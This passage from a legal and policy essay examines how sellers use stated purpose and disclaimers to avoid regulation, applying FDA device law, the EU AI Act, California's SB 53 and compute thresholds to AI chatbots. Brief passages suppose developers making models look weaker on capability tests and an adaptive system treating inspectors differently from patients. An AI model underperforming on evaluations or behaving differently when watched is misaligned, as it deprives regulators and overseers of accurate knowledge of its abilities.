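The best argument for a loose rule is that many people who need a lawyer can't afford one and already use chatbots instead. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) considers what the Nippon case could mean for these litigants. If OpenAI had to block personal legal questions, the tenant would probably have to face her landlord's lawyer with no help.

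Those figures measure how much people use AI, not whether it helps them win. A filing can also be expensive for someone who never chose to use a chatbot, as Nippon says happened to it. The people whom bad advice would hurt most are often the least able to recognize it. Someone who misses a deadline because of a chatbot may never learn that the chatbot was wrong, so a lack of complaints, like the one Texas legislators heard about in 1999, is weak evidence of safety.

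Dela Torre's case complicates the argument for access because she already had a lawyer. If Nippon's account is correct, her lawyer gave her the right answer and she ignored it because of ChatGPT's responses. A rule that helps people without a lawyer will also apply to people looking for a second opinion they like better.

Opponents of the Texas exemption also argued, according to the House Research Organization, that a client can sue an incompetent lawyer or complain to the state bar, but a software user had no such remedy. Legislators could provide a remedy without banning personal answers, by making companies liable for careless advice. New York's bill would create a right to sue, but liability would depend on whether a human would have needed a license to give the answer, not on whether the answer was careless. A correct answer about the tenant's dates could still break the rule, although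 she would have no damages to claim if it saved her home.

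## Stated purpose and general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

European law on medical products gives the maker's own words even more weight than American law does. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's "intended purpose" as its intended use "according to the data supplied by the manufacturer" on the label, in the instructions, in sales materials and statements, and in the clinical evaluation. The definition omits the product's design and what the maker knows about its customers, both of which the FDA can use as evidence of intended use.

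Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. A recital adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

### Brain Products and Snitem

BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold a system called ActiveTwo that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Its competitor Brain Products asked the German courts to stop the sales because ActiveTwo was not certified as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not sell the system for medical use. The law then in force covered products for investigating "a physiological process" and did not say whether the investigation had to be medical.

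In *Brain Products* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a product that measures how the body is working is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The judges gave the example of sports equipment that measures how organs are working but has no medical use. WHOOP later made a similar argument to the FDA about blood pressure, without success.

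In *Snitem* (2017), Philips wanted its software to count as a medical device. The software checked prescriptions against a patient's records in intensive care units. France required a national certificate for such software. Philips and the trade association Snitem argued that France could not add this requirement, because the software already had European certification as a device. The Court agreed that a function is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if the software never touches the body. A function that only stores or transmits records is not a device, even within the same program.

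A chatbot that reads a user's lab results and list of medicines does something close to what Philips' software did. But Philips had declared a medical purpose, and the Court said that without one, use in a medical setting does not make software a medical device. The two rulings therefore leave room for a company to offer a very capable chatbot and deny that it is for diagnosis.

Stephen Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that chatbots giving medical answers need approval as medical devices. They doubted that the models of the time could get it, because the models invented facts and could produce an almost unlimited range of answers, which made them hard to test. Their argument is strong for a chatbot sold to help with patient care, but weaker for a general chatbot, given *Brain Products* and the recital on general-purpose software. Much would depend on how a court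 read a company's advertising.

Once software is a device, though, presenting its output as information doesn't by itself exempt it from outside assessment. The Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in a class that an outside body must normally assess.

### The gap in the 2021 draft

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act also based its main duties on intended purpose. A system would be "high-risk" if it was part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needed outside assessment under EU law, or if its provider intended it for a listed use, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it worked and allow for human oversight.

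The Act's definition of intended purpose closely follows the one for medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains it as the use the provider intends, "as specified in the information supplied by the provider" in instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

That worked for a company selling a program to rank CVs. But a company selling a language model that could rank CVs, mark exams and write poems might state no purpose, in which case the draft gave it no high-risk duties. Those duties would fall on whoever turned the model into a hiring tool, possibly a small firm that knew little about how the developer had trained it.

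In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed applying an adapted version of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems. Its text exempted any provider that excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided the exclusion was in good faith and the provider had no good reason to expect misuse. This would have given a disclaimer legal force, as Texas did for legal software, although Texas did not require good faith. The final Act does not contain the exemption.

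### Duties that do not depend on purpose

Legislators instead added a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A model belongs in this chapter if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a developer can't take a model out of the category just by describing it differently.

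Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. The developer must also keep technical documentation and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, although open-source developers are largely exempt from the last two duties.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account evidence such as test results and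 the number of users.

These duties closed the gap for large-scale dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, but they do little about individual wrong answers. A developer can meet every duty without showing that its model gives safe advice on insulin.

The high-risk list does not cover most such answers either. It includes AI that helps judges research the law, but not a chatbot that tells a tenant she has a defense. It includes credit scoring, but not tips on which shares to sell. Emergency patient triage is on the list, but a chatbot that gives most other health answers is high-risk only if it is a medical device, which depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose.

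### Excluding high-risk uses in the terms

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider can't avoid high-risk status by banning high-risk uses only in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote those uses. The provider has to exclude them clearly and consistently in all its materials. If it presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable.

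Suppose a chatbot company prohibits customers from using its chatbot to screen job applicants, but its website features the story of a customer who halved its hiring time by having the chatbot rank CVs. Under the draft, the chatbot is high-risk. If the company removed the story and also excluded hiring in its manuals and sales talks, it would have a good argument that the chatbot was not high-risk.

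The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed AI has high-risk purposes, and says it "may set a high bar". Many providers explicitly advertise uses in recruitment or public sector decisions.

The presumption may also go further than the Act allows. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and uses a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. A provider that never mentioned hiring could argue that it had not specified that purpose, even if the use was foreseeable. The Commission could reply that "suitable for any task" specifies every task, including hiring. That seems the better reading when a provider has advertised its model so broadly, but it is less convincing when the provider has said very little. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

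Legislators have already gone beyond stated purpose for one kind of harm. The European Union's digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, and also any system for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. A disclaimer alone would not protect the provider of an image generator. The same test would be harder to apply to medical answers, because many people have good reasons to ask about their symptoms, while almost nobody has a legitimate reason to want the banned images.

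### When a customer changes the purpose

Article 25 of the Act gives a provider's duties to anyone further down the supply chain who changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. If a chatbot's maker has properly ruled out its use in hiring, and a staffing agency sets it up to rank applicants, the agency becomes the provider. American drug law places similar duties on a distributor who sells a product for a new purpose.

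The original provider must then help the agency. According to the omnibus, this includes providing enough documentation to assess compliance, describing known limitations and failures, and giving technical access for testing. But the provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system".

An exclusion can therefore help keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category and remove its maker's duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. This is fair to a maker that really doesn't want its product used for hiring, but it leaves the agency responsible for a system it may be unable to examine, which was one of the problems with the 2021 draft. The separate duty to document a general-purpose model for companies that build on it would reduce this problem in some cases.

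### California's SB 53

California also sets its threshold by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes operations from later training stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

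A developer of such a model must publish a report before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

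A developer's stated purpose for its model makes little difference to these duties, but SB 53 does prohibit false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Like the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, SB 53 does not require a developer to show that ordinary medical or legal answers are correct.

### Whether compute measures capability

Regulators chose compute partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an inspector can check it against records. Epoch AI, a research group, calls compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, recommended that regulators update the thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

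An early worry was that a fixed threshold would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

Anthropic has since provided evidence of the opposite problem. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Better algorithms had contributed more than additional compute to recent capability gains. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above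 10^26 operations.

Efficiency gains can quickly make a compute threshold out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared models on a single scale of capability and estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and with less than 10^25 about four months later.

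*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered "most" Claude models, so the strongest might still have exceeded 10^26. Nesov added that limits on compute could still work if the most dangerous capabilities need more than 10^26.

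Legislators could also lower the threshold. Anthropic has called for 10^25 since June 2026, according to 机器之心. Models between that figure and the current threshold already fall under the EU's stricter duties, so Kaplan's evidence counts more against California's law than against the AI Act. The Commission can also designate smaller models as subject to those duties. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

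Other measures have problems too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested setting limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied that this ignores what the model learns later. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a general capability index, compared with 149 for o3, according to figures 机器之心 reported from Kaplan's article. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

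Kaplan also warned that developers could make their models' loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. But they would have to sell a worse product or cheat to look weaker on capability tests. That is a good reason to add capability tests to any compute threshold, though regulators can run them only after a developer has trained the model. Compute still seems useful as a first filter, as long as regulators can also act on models below the threshold.

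### What applies in December 2026

The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but not the chapter on general-purpose models:

| Rules | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | In force since August 2025; models already on the market then have until August 2027 |
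| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | Available since August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | In force since August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | In force since August 2026; since December 2 for systems already on the market in August |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | In force since December 2 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
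| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

Article 25 is among the postponed provisions, so the staffing agency would not yet take on a provider's duties. SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026.

The European Union justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards telling companies how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said the EU had only given itself more time.

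The delay also gives companies a reason to launch early. High-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new dates, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years if its maker doesn't significantly change the design. A chatbot provider would find that harder, since it would probably want to replace the underlying model.

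## What the cases share and where they differ

Each duration in the table runs from the event named in its cell, so the durations are only roughly comparable.

| Case | Who drew the boundary | Words that kept the product out | Evidence beyond those words | What prompted a response | How long it took | The line in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | FDA, Supreme Court, then Congress | No medical claim at all | Nicotine's known effects; company documents | FDA findings about nicotine | 13 years from the FDA's 1996 claim of authority to the Tobacco Act | A separate tobacco law |
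| Supplement claims | Congress (1994), then the FDA (2000) | "supports", "helps maintain" | Pictures; an ingredient's history as a drug | FDA plans for stricter rules, and protests against them | Four years from the health claims law to the 1994 Act | Claims still allowed; looser enforcement on where the disclaimer goes |
| Ephedra | FDA, with an appeals court's approval | Weight loss and energy, not disease | Trials and injury reports | Strokes, heart attacks and deaths | Nearly seven years from proposed limits to the ban | Banned in supplements at every dose |
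| 23andMe | FDA | "information and educational use" | Reports linking a customer's DNA to disease | Wider retail sales, then missing data | Six years from launch to the FDA's order | Health reports are devices; ancestry reports are not |
| WHOOP | Congress (2016) and the FDA | "not a medical device" | What doctors use blood pressure for; the colored gauge | The feature's launch | Two months to the warning letter, eleven more to the closing letter | Allowed as wellness if the values are validated and the claims are not medical |
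| Utility tokens | Supreme Court (1946), with the SEC applying its test | "utility token" | Where issuers advertised; unfinished services | Sales to the public | One day for Munchee; eight years from that order to the SEC's new interpretation | Many tokens are not securities, but promises can make a sale one |
| Health chatbots | FDA, under the device definition | "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" | No ruling yet; design and known use could count | Product launches | Seven months from ChatGPT Health to the FDA's discussion paper | Undecided |
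| Companion chatbots | State legislatures and courts | "self care", "companion", fiction | What the chatbot tells users; what it can do | Deaths and lawsuits | About a year from the Garcia lawsuit to California's SB 243 | State laws apply; no FDA decision |
| Legal software and chatbots | Courts and state legislatures | "not a substitute for a lawyer" | Choosing and filling in documents for one user | A Texas committee's lawsuit | Five months from the ban to the exemption | Software with a clear notice is exempt in Texas; Nippon's suit against OpenAI was pending in October |
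| General-purpose AI in Europe | EU legislators | No stated purpose, or terms that exclude high-risk uses | Marketing; a model's capabilities and training compute | A gap in the 2021 draft | Four years from the draft to the first duties for models | Model duties in force; high-risk duties postponed |

The seller's words mattered in every case but rarely settled it. The clearest exception is the Texas exemption for legal software.

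### What the seller has to give up

Victor Fleischer, a law professor, calls this kind of maneuver regulatory arbitrage. According to his abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), people exploit "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment". They restructure the deal to reduce the regulation it faces while leaving its economics much the same. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, distinguishes arbitrage between countries from arbitrage between legal categories. Supplement labels are an example of the second kind.

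Fleischer's definition suggests comparing the cases by how much of the product each seller had to give up along with its claims. A supplement maker gives up almost nothing. WHOOP said its changes were only visual. 23andMe had to stop selling its health reports to new customers, because the claims were the product. Munchee could have dropped its talk of gains, but it would probably have raised much less money.

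A chatbot company can deny that its product is for diagnosis and keep giving the same answers, unless a regulator treats those answers as claims. This makes its position closer to a supplement maker's than to 23andMe's, although its answers look more like 23andMe's reports.

In Pollman's summary, Fleischer also listed five constraints on arbitrage: anti-avoidance rules, transaction costs, professional reputation, ethics and politics. Fleischer thought that reputation and ethics might be "almost trivial" in practice. In these cases, the law was the main constraint. The FDA's test of objective intent and the Supreme Court's test for investment contracts both let a judge look at the substance of a sale.

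### Visible harm

One explanation for the outcomes is that regulators look past labels once people get hurt. This fits the companion chatbots well, since state legislators and attorneys general acted without waiting to learn whether a "companion" was a medical device, largely because teenagers had died. It fits ephedra only in part, because injuries led to the ban, but the FDA used a power to remove dangerous supplements that didn't depend on what the label said.

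Several cases contradict the explanation. The FDA did not identify any customer who had been harmed in its letter to 23andMe. Its letter to WHOOP came two months after launch and described a hypothetical stroke. The SEC stopped Munchee's sale before anyone had lost money. L-tryptophan killed 38 people in 1989, yet Congress made supplements easier to sell five years later.

What the law required before a sale seems to explain more. If a product needed clearance or registration and the seller didn't have it, the agency could object as soon as it saw the product, and could argue about risk without waiting for an injury. Where the agency had to prove danger itself, as with ephedra, it needed years of evidence, including customer deaths. So visible harm matters most for products that don't need premarket review, and framing a chatbot as informational puts it in that group.

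Harm also has to be visible to the public. Pollman calls the public's tolerance of a business its "social license" and uses Uber, the ride-hailing company, to show how a business can lose it. Uber grew quickly by treating its drivers as contractors and avoiding taxi rules. In 2017, after a string of scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's license. Uber won a shorter license on appeal in 2018, after agreeing to report alleged crimes and accept an independent board for its British operations. Pollman argues that such pressure works only when people can see what the company is doing. A slow liver injury from a supplement may never be recorded, but a chatbot conversation leaves a transcript that a family can include in a complaint.

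### Warnings that go stale

The legal scholar Tim Wu has advised agencies facing a disruptive product to avoid formal rules and rely on "threats", such as warning letters and guidance. Threats are flexible and make an agency less likely to regulate too early or get the details wrong. Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, replies that threats can become weak defaults that last until a tragedy or some other shock. His main example is the FDA, whose approach to software in medical devices became outdated during a computer revolution. The Federal Communications Commission also began with threats against internet companies, but soon followed them with binding rules and enforcement.

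WHOOP's case supports Cortez's view that threats are weak, since the company ignored one and kept its product. It fits his account of inertia less well. The FDA rewrote its wellness policy in industry's favor without a tragedy to prompt it, so guidance can be too easy to change as well as too hard.

The FDA has not yet even made threats over generative AI. Many people had expected draft guidance in August, according to Covington (2026), but the FDA issued a discussion paper with 26 questions, by Innolitics' count, and no proposed change in policy. Asking first is defensible, given how fast the models change. But Cortez advises agencies that fear acting too early to experiment with timing rules or other forms of enforcement, and the FDA could do some of that while it waits.

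### Organized users and companies

Another explanation is that sellers and their customers organize and get an exemption written into law. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies for which changing the law is part of the business plan. In arbitrage, by contrast, a seller adapts its product to fit the existing categories. Regulatory entrepreneurs typically enter a legal gray area, try to become "too big to ban" and then mobilize their users politically. When New York's mayor proposed to limit Uber in 2015, the company added a button to its app that showed riders a 25-minute wait under the mayor's plan and sent them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor backed down.

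Of the older cases, the 1994 supplement law fits best, because retailers rallied their customers before Congress passed it. Texas also changed its law for legal software within months, though the record contains more about people who couldn't afford lawyers than about any campaign. Barry and Pollman note that states can usually change their laws faster than Congress can.

Crypto is the awkward case because the industry had money, customers and the president's support, yet the Clarity Act still failed a Senate vote. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that the vote was on a procedural motion, so the bill is technically still alive. AI companies did worse in 2025, when the Senate voted almost unanimously to drop a moratorium on state AI laws. Consumer genetic tests also had many buyers but did not get an exemption.

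Barry and Pollman's conditions may explain that last failure. They think a company needs a user base that can grow fast, frequent contact with those users, and a mix of affluent people and people with sympathetic stories among them. Most of 23andMe's customers had bought only one test. A chatbot company meets these conditions about as well as Uber did. Enormous numbers of people ask ChatGPT about their health every week, and some of them can't afford a doctor.

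So far the lobbying over medical AI has been more conventional. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) drew on the views of its members, including AI developers, and on a July meeting that FDA officials attended. The Chamber asked the agency not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition. Vaidya reported that health care providers are lobbying too.

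Whether any of this is bad depends on the law. Some rules mainly protect an established trade, and Barry and Pollman argue that a company with loyal users can overturn rules that do the public more harm than good. A chatbot maker could make this argument, with some justification, about lawyers' monopoly on simple legal advice. But Barry and Pollman also warn that such companies pursue the result that is best for themselves. Users will sign a petition to keep a product they like, but their signatures are weak evidence that its answers are safe.

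Companies may not need a statute. Barry and Pollman write that a credible promise not to enforce the law is "functionally just as good" for the business. That is roughly true for WHOOP, but too optimistic where private parties can sue over a rule that the agency doesn't enforce, as they have with supplement labels.

### Changes of government

In 2026 the regulatory lines for wellness devices and crypto tokens both moved in industry's favor, within ten weeks of each other. One possible explanation is that outcomes follow elections. The SEC's reversal is strong evidence for this, since the agency got a new chairman and then changed its reading of a test that had stayed the same since 1946. In August it went further with a proposal that Randall (2026), in *Atkins*, called a historic shift in US policy on digital assets.

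The older record fits a partisan explanation poorly, though. The SEC issued the Munchee order during Trump's first term and sued Ripple in the last weeks of that term. A Republican administration banned ephedra, and a Democratic president signed the law that freed supplements from most review. The FDA sent WHOOP its warning letter and closed the case under the same president. At the state level, Republican-led Utah and Tennessee have regulated therapy chatbots, and so have Democratic-led California and Illinois.

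The views of whoever runs the agency seem to matter a great deal when the boundary rests on discretion, and less when it rests on a statute. The FDA had spent years trying to control supplements under different legal theories, but after 1994 no commissioner could restore the authority Congress had taken away. Even this pattern has limits, because the FDA had a new acting commissioner by August, and its press release still tied the generative AI paper to the administration's aim of speeding up medical innovation.

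The two moves of 2026 shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence, because the same administration appointed the heads of both agencies and wanted lighter regulation in general. They are better evidence about this administration than about claims as a boundary. Neither rests on a new statute, so a later administration could reverse both.

The cases suggest that each explanation applies to a different outcome. The legal duty before sale has the most to do with how early a regulator objects, and leadership affects how hard it pushes. Organized support matters most for whether a concession lasts, because only a legislature can stop the next commissioner from reversing it. This is only a reasonable guess, since there are ten cases and several overlap.

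### New statements for every user

A supplement maker can have a lawyer check every word on the label, but a chatbot company can't check every reply in advance. Some replies may contradict the disclaimer, as Emilie's did, and that makes it harder to keep presenting the product as information.

People who build chatbots on top of general models make it harder still. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of patient support chatbots and European device law, cites a count of 1,055 customized health chatbots, 59% of which were presented as medical experts, for instance with "Doctor" or "Nurse" in the name or description. It also notes that personalization can turn general health information into something closer to medical advice. The user often supplies the personal details, so the company may not know in advance which of the two it is selling.

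The variety does give the company one advantage, since a regulator would need to show a pattern and not just one bad answer.

### One product, countless uses

AI's many uses probably make it easier for companies to keep presenting it as information than any of its other features do. Unlike sellers of nitrous oxide balloons, OpenAI can truthfully say that most uses of its product have nothing to do with medicine or law.

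According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the FDA's paper rests on the idea that generative AI raises distinct questions, including where an intended use begins and ends. Part of the problem is that a chatbot accepts whatever the user types, whereas a glucose sensor measures only glucose.

Users may be no better at finding the boundary. When FDA advisers discussed mental health chatbots in November 2025, one concern was that consumers may be unable to tell a device that needs approval from a wellness app that doesn't, according to Mondaq. A general chatbot could perform both regulated and unregulated functions in the same conversation.

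The advantage shrinks when a company builds a separate health product, as OpenAI did, or sells its model to clinics with examples of medical use.

### Answers as speech

Supplement makers won some of their freedom through the First Amendment, and AI companies start from a stronger position because their product consists of words. If courts treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech, a law that restricts what it may say about illness or eviction will be hard to defend. This makes it easier to keep presenting AI as information, though no one knows how much easier. The Garcia case settled without resolving whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech.

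The protection would also probably be weaker for personal recommendations than for general information, and regulators could still use a company's words as evidence of intended use.

### What the company can see

A chatbot company may have a customer's description of their pain, their lab results and their follow-up question about dosage, while a vitamin company doesn't know whether its customer has arthritis. Having this information makes it harder for the chatbot company to argue that medical use is incidental or, in a product liability case, unforeseeable.

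If a company's knowledge about its users counts against it, the company has a reason to study them less, and it can cite privacy as a respectable reason for not looking. This resembles the problem of silent token issuers. OpenAI's estimate of how many people show signs of suicidal planning is useful to everyone, including the lawyers suing OpenAI.

A company can also use such data to mislead regulators. Pollman writes that Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify officials posing as riders, then showed them a fake version of the app. No chatbot company in these cases has done anything similar. But a system that adapts to each user could treat an inspector differently from a patient, so test accounts are a poor substitute for access to records.

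### Testing the behavior

Anyone with an account can give a chatbot medical cases and count the mistakes, as the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health did. Finding out whether a capsule protects joints takes a trial and many months. Easy testing makes informational framing harder to defend in public, because critics can show what the product does regardless of its terms of use. It changes less in law, because failing a test does not make a chatbot a device, while selling it for diagnosis may, even if it passes.

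The benchmarks that the FDA has suggested for generative AI devices don't require a medical label, so researchers could also run them on general chatbots. The results would go out of date quickly, since companies replace their models often. They could also help the companies. If a general chatbot did well at triage, the argument for restricting it would be much weaker, even if its maker had never asked for review.

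### The cases nobody disputed

These cases all came to light because somebody objected, which probably makes regulators look more active than they are. Supplement makers have put structure/function claims on many thousands of labels, and most of those claims never led to a lawsuit or an appeal. Of the 1,055 health chatbots counted in *Reaching the last mile?*, none had approval from American, European or Australian regulators as of September 2024, though some may not have needed it. Most claims, even carelessly worded ones, probably draw no response from regulators or courts.

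The disputed products are also unusual in that they tend to have large sales, bold advertising or a combative founder. The table omits companies that quietly applied for clearance and products that nobody launched because the rules looked too expensive. The theory has the same weakness because Barry and Pollman draw mostly on famous companies such as Uber and Airbnb, though they mention a group that spent more than $20 million on a marijuana initiative in Ohio and lost.

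Even among the disputes, a judge rarely decided the main question. 23andMe complied, Munchee settled, and the FDA closed WHOOP's case. The rulings involve companies that were willing to pay for years of litigation, and those companies may have had better arguments than the ones that gave in.

A fairer test would choose the products before anyone knew which would cause trouble. Researchers could list every health chatbot in an app store on a given day, record its claims, test its answers and check five years later what regulators had done. The Inspector General's audit of supplements came closest to this, though its sample was not random. Until someone runs such a test for AI, the table is better evidence of how these disputes unfold than of how often careful wording succeeds.
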